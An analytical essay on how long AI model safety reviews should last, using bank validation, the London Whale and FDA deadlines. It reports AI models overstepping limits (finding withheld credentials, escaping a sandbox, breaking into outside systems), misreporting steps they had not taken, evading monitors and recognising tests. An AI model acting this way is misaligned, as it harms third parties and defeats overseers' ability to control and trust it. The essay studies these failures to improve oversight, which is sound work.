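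Nine of the ten reviewers whom the inspectors interviewed described some limitation on their work, such as time pressure or poor documentation, but only three had mentioned any limitation in their reports. In one case, reviewers had skipped an outside supplier's model because it was widely used and therefore trusted, and did not record the decision. The report form had no section for limitations. The Fed then added one, with time constraints among the examples. Ten interviews are a small sample, and the inspectors deliberately favoured higher-risk models. Still, these reviewers were employees reporting to their own managers, and outside AI evaluators have more reason to keep quiet. A published evaluation that doesn't mention time pressure is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator had enough time.

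The Fed responded by hiring permanent validators, based at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, who could review changes all year. The Federal Reserve OIG supported this but warned that a change made just before a model was used might still leave too little time for review. It also warned that in a smaller team, the same few people might review the same models every year and stop noticing their weaknesses. Some models already depended on a handful of specialists, one of whom was about to retire.

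The validation unit found weaknesses in the Fed's wider stress-test governance and noted that the Fed would typically have demanded that a bank correct similar ones. Examiners had evidently enforced the 2011 guidance in practice, though it was only guidance. Under the 2026 text, a bank with the same weaknesses would not face criticism merely for departing from the guidance.

### How a small shortfall grows

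A fixed window like the Fed's doesn't produce a long list of overdue reviews, because reviewers drop whatever they can't fit in. In a bank that validates all year, unfinished work piles up instead. The size of the pile follows from Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961:

backlog = arrival rate × time in the queue

If five models arrive every week and each takes ten weeks to get through, the queue holds 50 models at any time, including those being validated. The law describes long-run averages, and it holds however irregular the arrivals are, as long as the queue isn't growing or shrinking over the long run.

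A hypothetical bank has 600 models, each due for full validation every three years, which makes 200 revalidations a year. New models and material changes add another 40, so 240 validations fall due annually. Each takes one person eight weeks. A validator who works 48 weeks a year completes six, so the bank needs 40 validators. When all 40 are in place, a validation takes a sixth of a year, including holidays, and the law gives 240 × 1/6 = 40 open validations, one for each validator, with none waiting.

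Suppose two validators leave and the bank does not replace them. The other 38 complete 228 validations a year, 12 fewer than fall due. The table shows what happens next if demand stays steady and if it grows by 5% a year.

| Years since the departures | Waiting, steady demand | Weeks from due to done | Waiting, demand growing 5% a year | Weeks from due to done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
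| 1 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 | 24 | 14 | 36 | 17 |
| 3 | 36 | 17 | 73 | 25 |

This queue keeps growing, so it has no long-run average. The table instead shows the number of open validations divided by the number completed per year, which is how long a newly due model will take if validators work through the list in order. A 5% staff shortage nearly doubles that time within three years, and with modest growth in demand it almost triples.

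In practice validators wouldn't work in order. Business managers press for new models, which they cannot use without approval, while few people press for another review of a model that has been running for years. If the 40 new models and changes are validated first each year, all the delay falls on the old ones. The bank then appears responsive to anyone who asks for a validation, while its existing models get steadily further out of date.

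To clear the 36 waiting models in one year, the bank has to replace the two people who left and hire six more for that year. Those six person-years equal what it saved by leaving two jobs empty for three years. The vacancies only postponed the work, and in the meantime the bank relied on models whose validations had lapsed.

It also has cheaper ways to remove the backlog from its reports. If the 38 validators spend two fewer working days on each validation, they can complete all 240. Extending the three-year cycle by about ten weeks would have the same effect, as would moving some models to a lower risk tier with less frequent reviews. Any of these might be reasonable, and a bank that validates trivial models too often should do so less. But each also lets a manager report that nothing is overdue when the team has done no more checking. The PRA expects banks to have their tiering approach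 checked periodically, which makes convenient reclassification harder, but people outside the team would not easily notice that each validation was two days shorter.

Even 40 validators would not really be enough, because work arrives unevenly and time left unused in a quiet week in March can't be saved for a busy one in June. In the simplest textbook queue, with one reviewer, random arrivals and jobs of random length, the average number of open jobs is u/(1 − u), where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. A reviewer who is busy 80% of the time has four jobs open on average. At 95%, the average is 19. Larger teams cope better, but they also need some slack.

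Organisations that test AI models are small, and demand for their work is very uneven. An evaluator asked to test both Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra before their releases, two days apart, would have needed twice its usual staff for a few weeks. An AI company's launch date also tends to be fixed, so evaluators run shorter or fewer tests rather than let the queue extend much past the launch. The company may then truthfully report that it has no overdue reviews, because the unfinished tests lapsed when it released the model.

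### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's approval of a new risk model in January 2012 is a well-documented case of validators working under pressure. The chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. The London employee behind the biggest trades was nicknamed the London Whale by other traders. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

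The office measured its risk by value at risk, an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on all but the worst days. In January the office exceeded its limit, which pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit too. Senior managers approved a temporary increase. One of the office's mathematicians had already submitted a new value-at-risk model for approval in late November. The new model gave much lower figures, so the traders now had a strong interest in getting it approved quickly.

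The bank's validators, called the Model Review Group, approved the model at the end of January. According to the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), they had required only limited back-testing and had not analysed the results properly. They had noticed that staff ran the model by hand through a series of spreadsheets, which they called error-prone. They approved the model anyway on the understanding that the office would automate the calculations, and nobody checked whether it had. The task force found some evidence that the validators had sped up their review because of pressure from the office, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook the model's operational flaws.

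The office's value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million when it switched models, according to the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). This put the office within its limit, and the traders kept adding to their positions. In the spring, bank staff found that a formula in one of the spreadsheets divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the divisor twice as large as it should have been. The task force thought this error had probably halved the model's measure of volatility, but could not say how much it had lowered the final risk figure. In May the bank went back to the old model and raised its published first-quarter average for the office from $67 million to $129 million.

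The validators had the model for about nine weeks, slightly longer than the Fed's stress-test reviewers have, so a minimum review period of eight weeks would have changed nothing. Someone who checked the spreadsheet's formulas might have found the error in an afternoon, but the validators accepted a promise to automate the spreadsheet instead. The model was only part of what went wrong. The traders chose the positions, and their managers had other warnings. Even so, with a correct figure, the office would have stayed in breach of its limit at the time when executives could most easily have asked why.

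### Who pays for delay

A manager with a validation deadline and too few validators must either miss the deadline and report a backlog, as the invented bank does, or meet it by accepting less thorough reviews. Directors can see the backlog but usually can't see how thorough the reviews are, so a manager judged on overdue validations will be tempted to hurry. An AI company that promised to review every model within 20 days without adding reviewers would create the same temptation.

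Under a rule against using models before validation, a lending department has to wait for its model if the validation team is short of staff. The department's managers therefore have a reason to support a bigger validation team and to hand over well-organized documentation early. Exceptions can weaken the rule, however. An AI company could easily treat a competitor's launch as "an urgent business need." Banking practice suggests that anyone who grants an exception should also set an end date and a limit on use, such as release to a small group of customers.

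If the business bears the consequences of delay, it also has a reason to pressure the validators. At JPMorgan, the office pressed for approval of the new model because it could not get relief from its limit through the model until the Model Review Group approved it. A minimum review period would remove part of this incentive, since nobody gains by persuading a reviewer to finish on day 12 if the company cannot release the model until day 20. It would not have made JPMorgan's validators check the spreadsheet, but it would protect testing time when developers are late. If the company hands over its model a week late, the launch moves back a week, whereas with a fixed launch date reviewers would lose a week of testing.

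## Whether more review time finds more problems

Delaying a launch to protect testing time is worthwhile only if reviewers find problems in the extra days that they would otherwise miss. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by giving one team a week with an AI model and an equally skilled team four weeks with the same model. The closest case is Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. Anthropic monitored the model for weeks afterwards and published an account of what the review had missed.

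### The 24-hour review

With earlier models, Anthropic had let staff use a new snapshot as soon as it did well enough on routine tests during training. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for a day. Only a small testing group could use the model, and nobody could run it in Claude Code or other internal tools that let a model carry out tasks on company computers. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel.

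In one assessment, an AI auditor put Mythos Preview through simulated situations that might bring out bad behaviour. The team repeated this audit while suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test. Other assessments measured how well the model could evade safeguards, or checked whether it was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous skills. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive cryptographic keys. The team also ran the new model on a week of real prompts from staff's coding work.

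The model refused to help with the thefts, and the reviewers found no evidence that it was consistently pursuing goals of its own. They noticed that it sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it had not, and that it was better than its predecessor at completing a hidden task without a monitor flagging it. They recommended going ahead, and staff got the model after research leaders reviewed the findings.

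Anthropic then recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. In several cases, early versions found credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, for example by inspecting a computer's memory. When one researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped everyone's similar jobs. The model also posted a user's internal code on a public website against the user's wishes. Nearly all the incidents involved early versions, and Anthropic adjusted its training in response. The company acknowledged that it had not known how risky those versions were when it first let staff use them.

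Anthropic wrote in its retrospective that the most concerning behaviour had emerged only in monitored internal use, but one of its most striking examples came from a behavioural test. A simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a locked-down computer and send the researcher a message. The model did both and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Continued testing therefore found at least one serious problem that the 24-hour review had not, and a longer review might have found it too.

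Whether more time would have exposed the other incidents depends on why the review missed them. Anthropic concluded that the team should have rehearsed its tests on an earlier snapshot to fix any faults, and that the short window had encouraged the team to look for the most blatant failures. Extra days would have helped with both. But the automated auditor was poor at simulating the very long working sessions in which the worst behaviour occurred, and a small testing group could not try the model on as many kinds of work as the whole staff later did. A second week with the same auditor and group would not have fixed either problem.

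The size of the group using a model greatly affects how soon problems appear. If there were 40 incidents in the six weeks between first internal use and the system card, the company had about one a day. A testing group that did one-hundredth as much work with the model could expect roughly one every hundred days. Staff had also begun to give the model more freedom and check on it less often because it seemed so reliable, which testers are unlikely to do with a new model in its first week.

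Anthropic said it would repeat the review for future models, rehearse it beforehand, and run more tests inside the tools that staff use. Its list of improvements did not include a longer review period.

### What outside evaluators lose

Outside evaluators have more to gain from extra days than Anthropic's own team, because they start with less knowledge of the model and fewer tools built for it. As Charnock and colleagues argue, a short review period can lead outside evaluators to miss some dangerous capabilities and overstate others.

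Apollo needed time for a different reason when it declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. In preliminary tests it found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so Apollo judged that it could learn little without substantial further experiments. In a summary that it helped write and Anthropic published, Apollo said its testing was not evidence for or against the model's alignment.

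AISI had three working days with an early snapshot of the same model, and it did give Anthropic findings to publish. It saw no attempts to sabotage safety research. The model mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for each of two earlier models. Apollo saw such remarks far more often, presumably because it used different scenarios. But when AISI showed the model two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, so the low rate of remarks does not show that the model failed to recognize the tests.

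AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios, and that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely or only when confident of getting away with it. With more days, AISI could have tried more scenarios and had a better chance of seeing rare behaviour. Extra days would help much less with a model that waits until it is sure nobody is testing it.

Some questions also need deeper access. METR reported that OpenAI's internal monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol had caught it misbehaving, and worried that further training might teach later models to hide such behaviour from the monitors. According to METR, ruling this out takes deep access to the company's internal systems, so traditional testing before release cannot do it. More review time would not remove this obstacle for an evaluator who can only send prompts to a model.

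### How many trials rare behaviour takes

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of trials. The chance that a single trial misses the behaviour is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all miss it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)^n has to fall to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so n is about 3/p.

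Anthropic's monitoring found early versions of Mythos Preview trying to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of responses. At a rate of 0.01%, a reviewer would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt. With 10,000 responses the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is less than 10%. Clearly dishonest behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.0002% of responses, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require at least 1.5 million responses.

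The same arithmetic limits what a clean result can show. A reviewer who sees no misbehaviour in 1,000 trials can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. Mythos Preview tried to get round restrictions at one-thirtieth of that rate, and staff still ran into the behaviour because they used the model so heavily.

The total time depends on how long each trial takes and how many can run at once. The table is based on running 1,000 at a time.

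| How often the behaviour occurs | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it | Elapsed time, one-minute trials | Elapsed time, ten-hour trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1 minute | 10 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 30 minutes | 12.5 days |
| 0.0002% | 1.5 million | 25 hours | 1.7 years |

If trials are short and the company supplies enough computing, a review of a few days is long enough to test for even very rare behaviour. If trials are long, a reviewer with a week would still have about a one-in-five chance of missing behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, and would almost certainly miss the rarest behaviour in the table. A company could shorten the wait by letting reviewers run 10,000 trials at once instead of 1,000, so a cap on their use of the model can hinder them as much as a short deadline.

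The formula also assumes that test conditions match real use and that someone notices the behaviour when it occurs. If a monitor catches only half the cases, a reviewer needs twice as many trials. If the behaviour occurs only when a model has been working for hours on a real company's computers, no number of one-minute conversations will produce it.

### What computing cannot shorten

Reviewers can use more computing in place of extra days by running tests side by side, replaying old prompts, or letting a model work longer on each problem. In hacking tests run by outside groups, Mythos Preview's results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. A higher limit would probably have revealed more skill without adding weeks to the review.

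A single long task is harder to speed up, because each step depends on the one before. Reading the results also takes time. If an automated monitor wrongly flags 1% of 30,000 transcripts, someone has 300 false alarms to check. At 20 minutes each, that is 100 hours, or two and a half weeks for one person. Another AI model can do much of this reading, but it also makes mistakes.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic investigated break-ins by Claude models at real organisations, and its first review missed an incident. The models had been doing cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. Their instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test computers connected. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July. To save time, it had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. In August,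 staff came across the missed transcripts and found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

That incident took place before Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February. In its audit of the model, Anthropic had run about fifty rounds of twenty automated auditors, with each round following up on earlier results. The auditors clarified several narrow failures, such as occasional help with making illegal drugs when a request looked like an exam question, but found nothing that contradicted the main conclusions. Another fifty rounds would probably have added little, but nobody had noticed an existing transcript of a break-in.

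Haste affected how Anthropic interpreted the incidents as well as how many it found. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and explained away evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic attributed its earlier view partly to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly. It has since signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, and says it intends to give METR as long as it needs.

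The incidents also show that finding a problem doesn't always require more review time. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise like the one in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public code library. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models behaved similarly in about 30%. At 30%, nine runs give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The original runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, but nine can run in parallel, so a two-day review with the right test would probably have exposed the problem.

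Before the release, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted limits. A longer review would have helped only if someone had used the time to think of one. JPMorgan's validators had nine weeks with the London Whale model and still did not check its spreadsheets.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

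Researchers have more data on hurried decisions about medicines, because regulators record when they approve a drug and whether it later proves dangerous. Under a 1992 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges drug companies fees to pay for extra reviewers, and in return it aims to finish reviews by target dates. By 2008 it had promised to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

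Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They found that 14% of drugs approved shortly before the deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug was withdrawn from the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce these numbers. One of its officials objected that the agency approves the great majority of new drugs on their deadlines or shortly before them, as Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported. In July, Carpenter admitted that the study had left out four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA's records also had errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected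 result: 15% of the 88 drugs approved soon before their deadlines had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If wrong dates put four of the 13 in the wrong group, the true figures would be about 11% and 7%, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The two sides also seem to have defined "just before the deadline" differently, since only 28% of the drugs in the corrected data counted as near-deadline approvals.

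Carpenter returned to the question in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), which covered a longer period and more outcomes, including safety alerts. He and his colleagues found that approvals bunched just before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. Drawing on records of the FDA's advisory committees, they suggested that deadlines cut short the final stage of a review, when officials settle a drug's warnings and plan how to manage its risks.

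In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and FDA economist Clark Nardinelli also disputed this. They wrote that the 2012 analysis contained clear data errors and left out obvious confounding variables, which are other factors that could explain the result. After correcting these problems, they found no robust or statistically significant link. Nardinelli had an interest in defending his agency's record, and Carpenter in defending his own earlier finding.

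One possible confounder is how difficult each drug was to assess. Reviewers ask more questions about a drug with worrying trial results, so its review runs closer to the deadline. The same drug is more likely to cause trouble once it is on sale, even if nobody hurried the review. Carpenter and colleagues tried to account for such differences by comparing similar drugs, but researchers cannot easily match drugs on doubts that officials never wrote down. The evidence that deadlines made drugs less safe is therefore suggestive at best.

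The evidence on drug approval deadlines also concerns maximum review times, so it bears only indirectly on minimum ones. A drug approved a week before its deadline had usually been reviewed for longer than one approved months earlier under the same deadline. If the near-deadline drugs really were worse, the likely cause was the rush at the end, since their reviews were not especially short overall. An AI company that guarantees reviewers 20 days and schedules the launch for day 21 has also set a deadline, and its reviewers may rush in the same way.

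Carpenter and colleagues compare a deadline to a university rule that professors may spend at most 30 minutes grading a paper. The rule has little effect on professors who normally take 15 minutes. A minimum review period instead affects reviewers who would otherwise get less time. A guarantee of 20 days could greatly change the work of a team that would otherwise get three days, but would do nothing for evaluators who already get four weeks.

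### What a second week or a second month would add

A hypothetical model with twelve hidden problems shows how quickly repeated testing loses value. Three of the problems each occur in 1% of trials, three in 0.1%, three in 0.01% and three in 0.001%. Reviewers run 1,000 trials every working day, and their tests could in principle reveal any of the twelve. The table shows how many problems they should expect to have found, based on the formula for rare behaviour.

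| Working days | Trials so far | Problems found, on average | Added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 7.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 9.1 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 40,000 | 9.9 | 0.8 |

Reviewers find more problems on the first day than in the next 39 days combined. They find about one more in the second week, and take another two weeks to find one after that. The problems that remain are rare but not necessarily minor. If the public has a million exchanges a day with the model, behaviour that occurs in 0.001% of them will happen ten times daily.

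Real reviewers would use a second week to repair tests that had failed, follow up odd results and adjust their methods to the new model, rather than repeat the first week's work. A second week is therefore probably worth more than the table suggests, especially to an outside team that spent much of the first one getting its software to work. A second month would allow work that cannot fit into a week, such as designing the kind of experiment Apollo wanted or running a trial with human participants. It would add much less if the reviewers had no new ideas or could not get deeper access to the model.

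Monitored use adds the variety that reviewers lack. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Verma and Tkeshelashvili argue from the Mythos Preview case that testing before deployment remains necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. They favour releasing models in stages, with live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue. The case supports their view that monitored use finds the most problems. But monitored use reveals a problem only after the model has caused it. The damage from Mythos Preview was apparently manageable, but a more capable model might do something irreversible. Reviewers therefore still need time before deployment to look for the most dangerous behaviour, even though they will miss much of the rest.

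Long use without incident is also imperfect evidence of safety. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) cites the lack of warning signs from heavily used earlier models as evidence that they had no dangerous hidden goals. It accepts that a model could in principle avoid detection for many months after public release, though it considers this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

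Nobody has published a count of how many serious problems evaluators find in each additional week of review, or measured whether a company would learn more from an extra week than from a second team or deeper access. A company could begin to find out by recording the day reviewers found each problem. If reviewers were still finding serious problems on the last day of most reviews, the reviews would be too short.

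## How to set the length of the period and start the clock

Until a company has its own record of when reviewers find problems, it has to choose a provisional number of days for the review. It also has to decide when day 1 is. That decision gets less attention, but if the start is badly chosen, reviewers can lose a third of their time even if everyone follows the rule.

### When day 1 is

The period begins when reviewers first have working access, but people could disagree about what "working" means. The clock could start when the company grants access, when the interface starts to work, when the reviewers receive the documents they need, or when the company freezes the checkpoint. Suppose these happen on days 1, 4, 6 and 8. If the clock starts on day 1, a 20-day period ends on day 20, and the reviewers have everything they need for only 13 of those days. If it starts on day 8, the period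 ends on day 27.

Each event is easy to game if it starts the clock alone, and the company isn't the only party that could do so.

| Event that starts the clock | How someone could game it |
|---|---|
| Access granted | The company sends logins just before a holiday, or before its engineers have finished the interface |
| Access working | The interface works, but the company caps its use at a useless level or connects it to an old checkpoint |
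| Documents delivered | The company leaves out the awkward documents, or reviewers keep asking for one more to put off the start |
| Checkpoint frozen | The company freezes the model on time and then takes a week to arrange access |

A reviewer who needs 30,000 responses to look for a rare behaviour would take 30 days to collect them under a cap of 1,000 a day, which is longer than the whole review period.

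The safest rule is to start the clock on the first business day when all four conditions hold. Both sides should agree on the list of documents and the rate of use beforehand. The reviewers can then run a short acceptance test, in which they send a batch of prompts at the promised rate, complete one long task, check which version they have and open every document on the list. To stop reviewers from stalling, the company should be able to declare itself ready. The reviewers then have two business days to report a fault, and if they report none, the clock runs from the declaration.

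Two details need settling in advance. If the interface fails for more than half a working day, the review period should be extended by a day. Business days should follow the reviewers' calendar, since a company could otherwise count a public holiday when the outside team is off work.

### Where 20 business days comes from

The best-known figure is the 20 business days in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Under Appendix 3.4, companies give evaluation teams time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" their tests, as appropriate for the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate "for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Appendix 3.5 gives independent outside evaluators the same entitlement.

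The appendix gives no calculation for the 20 days. Its reasoning is in the list of five tasks, only one of which is running the tests. Because the figure is an example that covers "most" cases, a company could defend a shorter period for a simple, familiar test but would have trouble defending 20 days for a new kind of experiment. The appendix also doesn't specify which event starts the 20 days, so a company could count from the first login and claim to have followed it.

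AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for independent testing, rests on similar reasoning. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its conditions for credible evaluation as sufficient time for thorough assessment, adequate technical access, enough computing for exploratory tests, and control over methods and the presentation of results. Time is of little use without the other conditions. For example, a team with 20 days and no computing budget would spend most of those days waiting.

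Charnock and colleagues see advantages in windows of one to three weeks, which fit launch dates, need fewer of the developer's staff and give outsiders some confidence that a model is within acceptable limits. Longer windows allow deeper testing, but the developer has to supervise the work for longer and may have to delay the release.

They also suggest that a developer could partly make up for a short window by giving evaluators the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible answer. An evaluator could then see, for example, that the model would give a dangerous answer 2% of the time, instead of sampling hundreds of answers to estimate it. This works well for short answers and poorly for tasks that take a model ten hours. More information about the model also helps, but evaluators with only three days can't read much of it.

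One paper proposes levels of access that give outside evaluators at least 20 business days, even for a minor update, and longer for a model with a step change in capability. The paper found in January 2026 that no frontier company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days, although xAI had told the Future of Life Institute of a window longer than five weeks.

### A worked schedule

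The illustrative schedule below assumes a team of four that tests one kind of risk, such as a model's skill at hacking. The tasks broadly follow the order in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' testing bodies. That order starts with setting objectives and choosing tests, moves to elicitation and coding, and ends with running and debugging. The guidance covers only existing automated tests, so the schedule adds time to build a new one. The last column assumes the team has already practised on an earlier checkpoint.

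| Task | Full review, days | Five-day review, days | Full review after practice, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect test software and check it | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Read documents, set questions, choose tests | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try out existing tests and fix what breaks | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Elicitation: try prompts, tools and computing budgets | 3 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Design and build a new test | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Run all tests in full | 3 | 1 | 3 |
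| Debug and rerun | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Read transcripts, check automated grading, analyse | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Write the report | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 5 | 13 |

In the five-day version, the team skips the new test and the reruns, and spends only an afternoon on elicitation, using basic prompts. It can still run its old tests once and record the scores. If the model breaks into a simulated network and someone reads the transcript to confirm it, the company has learned something important in five days. If the model fails, the team can't tell whether it lacks the skill, refused, or hit a bug in the test software. A five-day review can therefore reveal a dangerous capability, but finding none is poor evidence that the model is safe.

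Practice on earlier checkpoints saves about a third of the time in this example. The team connects its software, reads most of the documents and builds the new test before the final model exists. It still has to run and analyse everything again, and to repeat part of the elicitation because prompts that worked on the old checkpoint may not suit the new one. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a developer can supply earlier checkpoints with little extra work through the same kind of interface it uses for released models, and the tests can run alongside training without delaying the release.

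Earlier checkpoints are also worth testing for their own sake. Charnock, Williams and colleagues cite a finding that remarks about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training OpenAI's o3. They warn that signs of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goal, can grow during training and then disappear from view. A reviewer who saw only the last checkpoint would have no reason to suspect scheming.

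A company might reasonably ask for a shorter period in return for early access. It should get one only if the reviewers confirm that their preparation carried over. Otherwise, it could hand over a nearly useless early version just to shorten the review by a week. Even if the preparation did carry over, the safer choice is to keep the 20 days and let reviewers use the seven days they saved for another test.

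### One floor or several

A 20-day minimum for every model is easy to check and avoids disputes over categories, but reviewers would spend much of the year on updates that need little review.

In its technical report on frontier capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, lists considerations that could set a sliding scale for the length of the review period. They include high-risk categories of capability, planned increases in model size, and how easily a company could reverse a deployment. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so a model with downloadable weights should get a longer review.

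The EU code already has a lower tier, in which a company need not use outside evaluators for a "similarly safe or safer" model. A model qualifies if it meets three conditions when compared with a reference model already judged safe. The company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially add to the risk. And the company must know of no difference in design, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

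The table gives one possible scale, again as an illustration.

| Model | Outside review, business days | Internal review afterwards, business days |
|---|---|---|
| Update no more capable than the last fully reviewed model | 5 | 2 |
| New model | 20 | 5 |
| Large jump in capability, or a risk that needs a new kind of test | 30 | 10 |

The five-day tier is stricter than the code's exemption, but it requires only a rerun of old tests to see whether anything has changed, which can be done in five days. Companies should always compare an update with the last *fully reviewed* model. If they compared each update with the one before, ten small gains could add up to a large one without triggering a full review.

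The people responsible for the launch date should not classify the model. Banks face the same problem when they can clear a validation backlog by reclassifying models. The company also has to choose the length of the review before it fully knows how capable the model is, because it learns that partly from the review itself. The default should therefore be 20 days. The head of internal review, who should not report to the product team, may propose the shorter tier based on quick tests during training. If the outside reviewers object, the default applies. Either the internal or the outside reviewers should be able to move a model up a tier, even halfway through a review if an early result is alarming.

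Reviewers also need a way to ask for more time. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that a hard end date can discourage evaluators from pursuing an unexpected finding. METR and the non-profit Redwood Research planned two days on site when they investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI agreed to two more visits, and the work took six days. A company could allow an extension of up to ten business days for any serious question that reviewers have documented but not resolved. Setting that limit in advance would keep the review from becoming open-ended.

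### Time for internal reviewers

Employees need time to turn outside reviewers' findings into a decision. They have to reproduce an alarming result, find out why the company's own tests missed it and check any fix. If the report arrives on the afternoon before the decision, they can do little more than forward it. OpenAI had only one full business day between receiving SecureBio's final report on GPT-6.2 Astra and releasing the model, though it had seen the preliminary findings two weeks earlier.

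Five protected days after a 20-day outside review would bring the total to 25 business days, or five weeks. Those five days are modest compared with the three weeks that the Federal Reserve's stress-test reviewers had to check changes. "Protected" means that managers can't assign the reviewers to launch work during those days, and that the days begin only when the last outside report has arrived. If the outside team finishes early, the decision date should not become earlier, because that would give the company a reason to hurry the team.

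Internal reviewers also need time for their own tests, which they can run while the outside team works. The EU code's 20 days also apply to internal reviewers.

### Whether the period must come before internal use

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR argued that testing before public release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk. It recommended better monitoring and control of models to address the dangers of internal use. An incident in 2026 strengthened the argument. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recount how OpenAI models undergoing internal tests got round restrictions on internet access and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A review that only has to finish before the public launch does not protect against incidents during internal testing.

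It doesn't follow that staff should wait 25 days before using a new model. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so a longer wait before ordinary staff use would not have prevented it, though a better-sealed test environment might have. Monitored staff use also reveals problems that a small test team misses. If a company uses each model to help build the next, a long ban on internal use would slow all its later work.

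A two-step rule fits these facts better. Before wide internal use, a small group should review the model for about five business days, longer than Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. Staff can then use the model under close monitoring, but it can't act alone on important systems. The full review period has to end before the company releases the model publicly or lifts those internal limits. The limits matter because some models never go on sale, and if only a release started the review, a company could run its most capable model internally for a year with no outside test.

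The EU code has a weaker version of this. It calls for a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market, and for lighter tests at "trigger points" during development. A company may define these points by who has access to the model.

### What the delay costs

If a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day, a hypothetical but plausible figure, a guaranteed review period of 25 business days, or five weeks, would cost the developer $350 million. The guarantee usually adds less than that, because some of the review would have happened anyway. A company that already allows ten business days would wait three more weeks, at a cost of $210 million. During those weeks, its engineers can also finish work on filters and serving software that the launch requires anyway.

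A wait before each release also doesn't make releases less frequent. A company that finishes a model every 110 days and holds each for five weeks still releases one every 110 days, as long as its engineers work on the next model in the meantime. Its customers get each model five weeks later than they otherwise would.

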